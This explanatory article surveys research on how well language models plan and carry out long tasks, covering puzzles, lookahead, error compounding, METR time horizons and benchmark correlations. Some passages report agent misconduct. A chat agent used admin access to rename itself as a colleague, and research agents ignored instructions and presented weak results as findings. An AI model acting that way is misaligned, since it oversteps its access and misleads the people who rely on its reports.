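| Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table, the hand is empty |
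| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y | X is on Y, the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty | The hand holds X |

An action is possible only if all its preconditions are true. The three moves that solve Sussman's puzzle, in which C starts on top of A, become six actions:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put down C.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
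6. Stack A on B.

A checking program starts with a list of every fact that is true at the start. Before each action, it checks that the action's preconditions are in the list, and after each action it updates the list. The plan is valid if every action is possible when it is reached and the goal is true at the end. If a model leaves out step 2, the program rejects the plan at "Pick up B", because the hand is still holding C. It also rejects a plan that stops after step 4, because A is not yet on B.

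Researchers can also disguise a problem by replacing every name with a random string. "Unstack C from A" might become "qvx r7 m2", and the names in its preconditions would be replaced too. The problem itself is unchanged, so a planning program can solve it just as easily. But a language model that relies on what it has read about blocks and hands can no longer use that knowledge.

### From PlanBench to reasoning models

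PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, became a common test of planning in language models. Its Blocksworld problems are small, with at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Still, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) notes that early models could not solve such problems reliably, and that some could not solve a single disguised one. Several studies concluded that language models match patterns in text and cannot plan.

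Developers then began to train reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. An early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, was still poor at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. It solved about 10 to 12% of the problems in a study cited in *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026).

Corrêa and colleagues' own test shows how much difference the new training made. They generated 45 new problems of each of eight kinds from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools. Three planning programs, two of them winners at the competition, had 30 minutes per problem.

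| | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

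All the models in the table except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 are reasoning models. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 probably came from its training on problems that require reasoning.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small lead over the best planning program, solving 11 more problems. The three planning programs also have different strengths, and using the best one for each kind of problem would have solved 253. Gemini did particularly well on problems where the same few steps repeat. For example, it solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while the best program solved 31. It did much worse at coordinating planetary rovers, solving 16 problems while the best program solved 34.

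### What the disguise reveals

Disguising the names reduced DeepSeek-R1's total by 41%, GPT-5's by 26% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, depended little on the meanings of the words.

Gemini does not seem to have relied on remembered methods for solving these kinds of problem. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds despite the disguise, for instance identifying Sokoban from the grid and the rules for pushing, but never recognised the other four. If it had relied on remembered methods, the disguise should have hurt it much more on the kinds it did not recognise, but it lost seven of the 104 problems it had solved among the recognised kinds and seven of the 141 among the others.

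Making a valid plan doesn't always take much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This method always works, and it gives the shortest solution to Sussman's puzzle. With hundreds of blocks, it wastes many moves taking apart towers that were already partly right, but the test accepted any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues note that planning programs still have a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible.

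The programs also need far less computing power. They typically run for seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since the comparison, so the results probably understate what language models can now do.

### A corridor and a sliding puzzle

Monti and colleagues reduced Sokoban to a corridor with one player, one box and one goal. In a six-square corridor with the player on the first square, the box on the third and the goal on the sixth, the solution is to move right four times. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120B on corridors of up to 100 squares. All three got worse as the corridors grew, and they struggled when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves.

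Monti and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a fundamental limit on planning ahead, but they think the main cause was that the models miscounted the squares. A corridor offers no alternatives to compare, so it tests counting and keeping one's place more than planning.

Corrêa and colleagues' results also rule out a general limit of about 25 moves. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for an elevator taking passengers to their floors. Every object in those problems had its own name, so the models did not have to count a row of identical symbols. *SokoBench* tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, and two other models. Stronger models than these three were already available when the paper appeared.

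In the 8-puzzle, eight numbered tiles and a gap fill a 3×3 grid, and the solver chooses which neighboring tile to slide into the gap at each move until the numbers are in order. No solvable arrangement needs more than 31 moves. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) gave 50 of these puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and the small model Llama 3.1 8B, without letting them write code.

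GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles at the first attempt when the prompt included examples of how to search. Many of the models' attempts failed because of an impossible move, which suggests that the models had lost track of the board. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68% when it was told its error and the length of the shortest solution, and could make three more attempts from the last valid position. Its solutions in this setup averaged 49 moves, though 21 would have been enough.

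Schepanowski and Ling then tried to separate planning from keeping track of the board. At each turn they showed the model the current board, the possible moves and the previous move, and asked for one move. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. GPT-5-mini made nearly 47 moves on average, but the tiles ended up only about six squares closer to their places in total.

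The test procedure may have caused much of the failure that they take as evidence of poor planning. The model had to start again at every turn, without the plan behind its earlier moves or a list of the positions it had already visited. A person who saw only the current board and the last move might also keep returning to the same positions. GPT-5-Thinking had solved 30% of the puzzles when it wrote out the whole solution at once, so it had more planning ability than a score of zero suggests. Newer models may also do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 50% more competition problems than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the version tested on the 8-puzzle.

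### Whether models use what they foresee

A reasoning model often writes out what might happen several moves ahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this affects the moves it chooses. They had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares, where players can put a piece on any empty square. They used GPT-5 to turn each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves and replies it considered.

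Models that considered more moves and replies won more often. Their success depended on how many first moves they compared, and looking further ahead made no measurable difference once Chen and colleagues controlled for this number. The models looked 1.8 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves, while earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead. The comparison is only approximate, because that research inferred people's depth from the moves they made, while Chen and colleagues read the models' depth from text.

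They also tested several formulas for how a model chooses its move. Each formula gives a position s a score h(s) for simple features, such as three pieces in a row. The value of a possible move that leads to s is

V(s) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min V(s′)

where s′ runs over the positions after the opponent's replies, and the formula takes the lowest value because the opponent will choose the worst reply for the model. The weight γ is how much the later positions count. At γ = 1 only the end of each line of play matters, and at γ = 0 the player ignores everything after its own next move.

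Suppose move X scores 5 now but −2 after the opponent's best reply, while move Y scores 3 now and 2 after the best reply. A player who looks ahead fully chooses Y, because 2 is better than −2. The formula gives X a value of 5 − 7γ and Y a value of 3 − γ, so a player chooses X if γ is less than one third.

For every language model that Chen and colleagues analysed in this way, the short-sighted formula with γ = 0 predicted moves better than full lookahead. On turns where only one formula was right, the short-sighted one was right 1,236 times and full lookahead 512 times. Earlier research had found the opposite in human players. One possible explanation is that the models' written trees were incomplete. If a model considers the opponent's best reply but doesn't write it down, the full formula will overrate the move. But Chen and colleagues also tested the models with selected paragraphs of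 the written reasoning removed, and the results again suggested that the models' choices depended mainly on positions close to the current one.

The detailed analysis covered only 14 models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish only summaries of their models' reasoning. It left out GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, although both played in the tournament. Outside researchers therefore can't easily check whether these companies' stronger, more recent models also fail to use their own predictions.

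### Choices that ignore delayed costs

A short-sighted choice does the most harm when its bad effects appear later. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this with questions that a model answers by following links in a network of facts. To find out where a film's director went to school, for example, the model follows a link from the film to the director and then one from the director to the school. The simplest method is to score the available links at each step and follow the one with the highest score.

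Wang and colleagues studied traps, first steps that score well but lead to a poor result. The simplest method fell into a trap 56% of the time, and after its first error it recovered in only 5% of cases. Keeping several of the best-scoring paths open raised the trap rate to 72%. When the system simulated a few steps ahead before choosing, it fell into traps 24% of the time and recovered in 22% of cases. A more thorough search, which also used the simulated outcomes to revise the values of earlier steps, improved these figures to 18% and 30%.

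The paper also proves that step-by-step scoring can fail by any margin. If the scores favour action a over action b, we can always construct a world in which a leads to nothing and b leads to a reward as large as we like. The proof is correct, but it concerns the worst case. A system that looks three steps ahead can fail just as badly if the reward is four steps away.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is different from planning. However, their main experiments used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o models, which are not reasoning models, and their set-up forced the step-by-step choices. A reasoning model can compare several possible futures in writing before it acts, although the four-in-a-row results suggest that it may then ignore them. Training can apparently provide some of the missing foresight. On simulated household tasks, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting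 succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for one that used the more thorough search.

Stronger models also fail when a problem requires a very long chain of reasoning. In *LongCoT*, Motwani, Nichols and colleagues collected 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Each problem is short and has an answer that a program can check, but solving it may take tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Leading models can do each step on its own, but GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%.

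These scores do not distinguish bad planning from small mistakes, which add up over such long solutions. They also date from the benchmark's release. Epoch AI lists a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September.

### Two planning abilities

Planning may itself consist of separate abilities that improve at different rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave models 1,040 questions of eight kinds from a test called ACPBench Hard. Several of the kinds are easy to illustrate with Sussman's puzzle:

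- Which actions are possible now?
- What will be true after the hand puts C on the table?
- Which facts must become true at some point in every valid plan? One answer is that nothing is on A.
- Which actions can never become possible? Stacking a block on itself is an example.

The first two questions concern a single step. A model cannot answer the last two by following one promising sequence of steps, because they concern every situation that could arise.

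Huang and colleagues compared statistical models with one to four underlying abilities. The one that best balanced accuracy and simplicity had two abilities, both of which a question may require. It gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, and b₁ and b₂ are how much of each the question demands. If a model's first ability is 2 units above the demand and its second is 1 unit below, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.27, or 24%. Improving the first ability by another 2 units raises this only to 26%. Process overlap theory explains human test scores by multiplying chances in the same way.

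Huang and colleagues use "operational reasoning" to mean checking which actions are possible and working out their immediate effects. Larger models were much better at this, as were models that reasoned at length before answering. Greater size and longer reasoning both barely improved "structural enumeration", which means working out which situations can arise and which cannot be avoided. With long reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered 93% of questions about whether a given plan works but only 7% of questions about actions that can never become possible.

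Models looked much better at the second ability when the test supplied possible answers. On the questions about impossible actions, they averaged 63% in a yes-or-no format, where guessing would give about 50%, and 3% when they had to find an answer themselves. Huan and colleagues' experiment with mathematical training measured planning with the original ACPBench, which uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so the trained models' scores may overstate how well they could plan without supplied answers.

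The finding rests on only eleven models from three families, Qwen, Gemma and Granite. The largest had 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. Huang and colleagues say that they left out stronger commercial models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and that the second ability might emerge in larger systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are compatible with this but don't establish it, because a model can produce a valid plan by putting every block on the table and then building the towers, without working out which situations are impossible.

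### Whether a plan made with tools counts

Schepanowski and Ling did not let models write code, because a search program could then solve the 8-puzzle without the model devising a strategy. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable arrangements, and an ordinary computer can quickly search them all. Schepanowski and Ling accept that using tools is a form of reasoning, but argue that a test that allowed code would measure programming.

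That is a good reason to forbid code when testing what a model can do by itself. But whether the model or a program found the plan makes little difference to someone who needs one. The model and its tools can fairly share credit for the plan, while the model alone gets credit for describing the problem correctly and choosing or writing a suitable program.

Language models often make mistakes when they describe a problem to a planning program. When Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini access to such a program, the model's results on corridor problems improved only modestly. The program's plans were correct for the problems it received, but the model had often described a corridor of the wrong length. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models did not use the tools well enough to be included.

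Huang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B write a program to list every situation that could arise. On questions about whether a situation was reachable, the model was right 35% of the time when it used its own program and 57% when it reasoned in words. Most failures came from errors in the programs. Across all eight kinds of question, the program produced a correct list in 325 of 1,040 cases, and the final answer was right in all 325. When the researchers supplied a complete and correct list instead, accuracy on the reachability questions rose to 70%.

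Language models have improved greatly at short, checkable problems, and writing a search program or turning a description into exact rules resembles those problems. So where someone can state a problem exactly, a model that does well on tests may need little planning ability of its own, because a program can do the searching. The problem of organising a conference can rarely be stated that exactly. A planning program can choose only from the actions on its list, so if nobody thought to list moving a talk online, the program can't include that in a plan when a speaker misses a flight.

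## How well language models carry plans out

Language models that can write a good plan still make mistakes when they carry one out, and the risk of a mistake grows with the length of the task. How far they get depends on how often they make mistakes and how they respond to them. The best models of 2026 can finish about half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. AI agents that attempted open-ended research the same year failed, even though they completed all the engineering.

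### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length that a model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length it completes 80% of the time.

| Accuracy at each step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
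|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its test score, but it lets the model finish tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slow while models are rapidly getting better at long tasks. Two models with almost the same score on a short test can also differ greatly in how long a task they can finish.

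### What the formula leaves out

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes the assumption that errors are independent as a useful starting point that experiments have not confirmed. Models sometimes correct their errors, which lets them complete longer tasks, but one error can also make the next more likely, which has the opposite effect.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the value of correction with a hypothetical agent in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. At each step, the agent has a 3% chance of introducing an error if its work has none, and an existing error has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. If the agent never corrects errors, it avoids such a failure in only about 10% of 100-step runs. A 25% chance of correcting an existing error at each step raises this to about 60%, even though the chance of introducing an error stays the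 same.

Small models recover from errors less often than that. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of tasks that require a series of tool calls. The model made at least one error in 79% of its attempts on one set and 96% on the other. It later corrected only about 19% of its faulty steps. Another language model judged what counted as an error, so these figures are approximate.

An uncorrected error often spreads. If an agent forgets to remove duplicates from a list of customers, every later total will be too high, but the totals will still agree with one another. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how agents reuse such faulty results and then patch individual symptoms without checking the original assumption.

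Showing that one error causes the next is harder. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4's attempts to edit a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or failures may simply have been more common on difficult programs. Comparing runs of the same model on the same task reduces this problem. One study that did this found that an unusual tool call raised the chance of the next call being unusual by 22.7 percentage points.

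### Carrying out a supplied plan

Sinha and colleagues measured execution separately from planning by giving models the plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter English words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is worth 12, "chair" −40 and "river" 7, the correct totals are 12, −28 and −21. The sequence of words is the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, so the model only has to look up each number and keep the total up to date.

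Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy at each turn fell as the task went on. If it had stayed constant, an error rate of about one turn in 22 would have produced the same result.

This could happen because the record of the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested the two explanations separately by editing the record. When they replaced all the earlier answers with correct ones, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further as they inserted more. They call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that pre-training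 teaches a model to continue a text's existing pattern, and a text full of wrong totals probably continues with another one. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but not by the mistakes in it.

Earlier mistakes did not make reasoning models less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every earlier answer was right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. They also made each calculation without referring to their earlier answers, which may explain the result too. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, which gives this second explanation some support. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully stop earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy.

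The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make one error about every 9,800 additions and Gemini 2.5 Pro one about every 540. All these models date from 2025, and later ones can probably do more.

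The task covers only part of execution, because nothing unexpected happens, no other person is involved, and the scoring gives no credit for finding and correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long practical tasks. They also report self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

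### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Apple, tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 31 moves for five disks and 255 for eight. Claude solved almost every five-disk puzzle and almost none with eight or more disks. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models began to fail, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to harder planning tasks, and many people read the study as proof that reasoning models cannot really reason.

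Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, made three main objections:

- A complete list of moves for a large tower is longer than the models can write in one answer. In one case a model stated that it was stopping to avoid making the answer too long.
- Another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, has no solution for six or more pairs with the boat that the researchers specified. The models got zero for failing to solve it.
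- When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models almost always wrote a correct one.

Shojaee and colleagues then removed the unsolvable river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks, but the models still failed on some of the remaining puzzles. The solution for eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at roughly ten tokens per move, and the models could write 64,000. They typically made their first wrong move around the fortieth, rather than choosing to stop early. Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because he ran few trials and many textbooks contain the method for the Tower of Hanoi.

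A constant error rate per move cannot explain the collapse either. If Claude solved 95% of the puzzles with five disks, it got about 99.83% of its moves right, and at that rate it would have solved about 66% of the puzzles with eight. Its moves must have become less accurate on larger puzzles. It made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first error before the fiftieth move with twelve.

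In the most informative test, Shojaee and colleagues put the full procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The same thing happened with a puzzle about swapping coloured checkers, which the models are less likely to have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues took this as further evidence of weak reasoning. Sinha and colleagues think the models already know the plan for the Tower of Hanoi, since they begin with a long run of correct moves, but have trouble carrying it out. If so, it isn't surprising that giving them the plan made little difference.

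This explanation fits the Tower of Hanoi well but the river puzzle poorly. With three pairs, the river puzzle's solution has only 11 moves, and Claude got no further than about the fourth. Losing one's place in a long procedure can't explain a failure that early. Either the model could not find a plan, or it could not check its moves against the rules about who may be left with whom.

The study shows weak execution in one puzzle and probably weak planning in another, but other models have since surpassed the ones it tested. GPT-5 later wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps in Corrêa and colleagues' test. A model can also avoid execution errors by writing a program, as in Lawsen's test, but this doesn't work when a step requires judgement, such as deciding whether a supplier's vague reply means yes.

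### Recognising a need and acting on it

Some of Shallice and Burgess's patients knew what they were supposed to do but did not do it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests four small language models for a similar gap. The models received arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and factual questions with a search tool.

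The researchers first had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted the tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then made the tool available and recorded whether the model used it. In arithmetic, the models made the wrong choice about whether to use the calculator in 26.5% to 54% of cases. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, needed the calculator for 2,085 of 4,000 problems but used it for only 526 of them. Qwen3-8B mostly erred by using the calculator when it did not need it.

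The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity, whether the tool was necessary. In the two models they traced case by case, the classifier was right in most of the cases where the model chose wrongly. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models often detect that they need help but fail to act on it.

"Recognise" may be too strong, because a classifier can detect the length of a sum, which correlates with its difficulty, even if the model never uses that information to estimate its chance of answering correctly. But the information was usable, since letting the classifier decide whether to call the tool cut Qwen3-8B's wrong choices in arithmetic from 42% to 9%. On factual questions, where the wording reveals less about difficulty, wrong choices fell only from 30% to 20%.

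The test also counts needless use of the calculator as an error, although it uses almost no resources. The four models tested have at most 8 billion parameters, so the study does not show how often the strongest models fail in this way.

### Mistakes that nobody corrects

In longer runs, small errors can turn into failures. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Turner in the list of users, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for an answer. The task required hardly any planning, and the agent twice had evidence on its screen that something was wrong.

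In a study of 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, the first serious error typically came about a fifth of the way through a run, and the visible failure came much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude, itself a language model, annotated the runs after reading each one in full.

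No response to a problem removed the error in any of the 95 runs. However, the researchers chose only runs that had failed, so they would often have left out runs in which an agent corrected its mistake. The study is therefore better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often agents recover. It also found that some failures had nothing to do with the agents' abilities. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a company's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then submitted an answer that no agent had written.

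Vending-Bench, a test from early 2025, has a model run a simulated vending machine business. Each decision is simple, such as ordering stock, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. According to Wang, Wen and colleagues, every model in the original test went off course in some runs. Models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck repeating themselves. These breakdowns did not coincide with the model's context window filling up, so running out of memory does not seem to explain them. *The Horizon Gap* notes that, across research on long tasks, runs similarly tend to go either well or disastrously wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

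Some mistakes also have effects outside the agent's own files. For example, a payment may go through without the agent receiving confirmation. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice, and restoring an earlier copy of its files would not bring the money back. In LIMBO, a 2026 benchmark cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, leading models duplicated requests of this general kind in 56% to 74% of cases.

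### Tasks that take people hours or weeks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. A task's length is the time a person needs to do it, and a model may be much faster or slower. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon.

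METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR's later *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a lower limit of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

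A 50% success rate is too low for many purposes. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so the true gaps may be larger or smaller. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the 80% horizon is also growing, doubling about every 4.2 months.

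MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, sets much longer tasks. A model has to rebuild an existing program from scratch, and some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code. The model can work by itself for weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the best model scored 56%. This is strong evidence that models can keep a long project going, at least when an existing program defines exactly what they have to produce, which is not the case in a project such as organising a new conference.

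People can also learn as they go during a long project. Epoch AI tested whether models can too by having them play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly. It found little evidence that they improved with experience.

An agent's success also depends on the software around the model, which controls what information the model sees and keeps. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in small, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. The foundation uses the lower score to compare models. The gap suggests that some apparent limits on a model's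 execution come from how it receives and stores information. An occasional sound similarly helped Manly's patients to divide their time.

### AI agents as researchers

Research tasks test how well a model carries out a plan when nobody can define success exactly in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

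The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original researchers, so coming up with an approach was not the main difficulty. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings.

Many of the problems were failures of execution. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They ignored instructions about how long to spend exploring and how long the paper could be. They had other AI systems review their drafts, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats when they needed to run better experiments.

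Both agents stopped too early. They finished with hours left of their six days and more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although the instructions encouraged them to spend it and no AI review had recommended acceptance. More time might therefore not have helped, even though the work took the original researchers months.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is a less likely explanation. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

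## Whether test scores predict practical performance across AI models

AI models that do well on tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge usually do better than average on practical tasks too. The correlations are at least as high as those among people's test scores, but much of this may come from comparing new or large models with old or small ones. Among leading models of about the same age, test scores seem to be much weaker predictors of practical performance, particularly of how well a model recovers from mistakes and whether it stops at the right point.

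### How well benchmarks agree

Epoch AI compares benchmarks by rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two benchmarks put the models. If n models took both tests and d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models took a mathematics test and a coding test, and ranked in the same order on both except that the first and third swapped places. Those two models' ranks each differ by 2 between the tests and the other three don't change, so Σd² is 8 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

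Across 17 benchmarks, the median pairwise rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. For comparison, the highest of the 55 correlations among the Wechsler tests in the Scottish sample was 0.72. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at coding. But none of the categories is planning or execution, so these figures don't directly show how well skill at mathematics predicts either.

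Some pairs of benchmarks have only five models in common. For any order of the five models on one benchmark, there are 120 possible orders on the other, and 14 of those give a rank correlation of at least 0.7. Two unrelated benchmarks would therefore have a correlation that high about 12% of the time.

The spread of release dates matters more because, as Epoch AI points out, models from very different years will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. A school that tested pupils aged five to fifteen in spelling and long jump would also find a high correlation, because older pupils are better at both.

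A hypothetical example shows how much differences in release date can raise the correlation between two benchmarks. Suppose models gain 10 points a year on each benchmark. Among models released on the same day, scores on each have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two sets of scores are uncorrelated. If release dates are spread evenly over three years, they add 10² × 3²/12 = 75 to each benchmark's original variance of 25. The benchmarks share only the variance that comes from release dates, so their correlation is 75/100 = 0.75. If all the models came out within one year, the correlation would be 0.25.

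### One large dimension and a small one

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same kind of data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

The first component captured about half of the variation, and its weights are all positive and fairly similar. For example, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest has a weight of 0.28, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs, has 0.23. Many models had not taken every test. Epoch AI estimated their missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

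The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. Four benchmarks of practical tasks had large positive weights, including OSWorld (operating a computer) and the Factorio Learning Environment (building a factory in a game). Two tests of understanding images or video had negative weights, and so did FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems). The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

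A second component always contrasts some benchmarks with others, because it must have some negative weights to be unrelated to a first component whose weights are all positive. Any benchmarks could have ended up on opposite sides, but here practical tasks were opposite advanced mathematics. So among models at the same general level, those that were better at practical tasks tended to be somewhat worse at advanced mathematics.

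### Deep or contingent

Epoch AI describes two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

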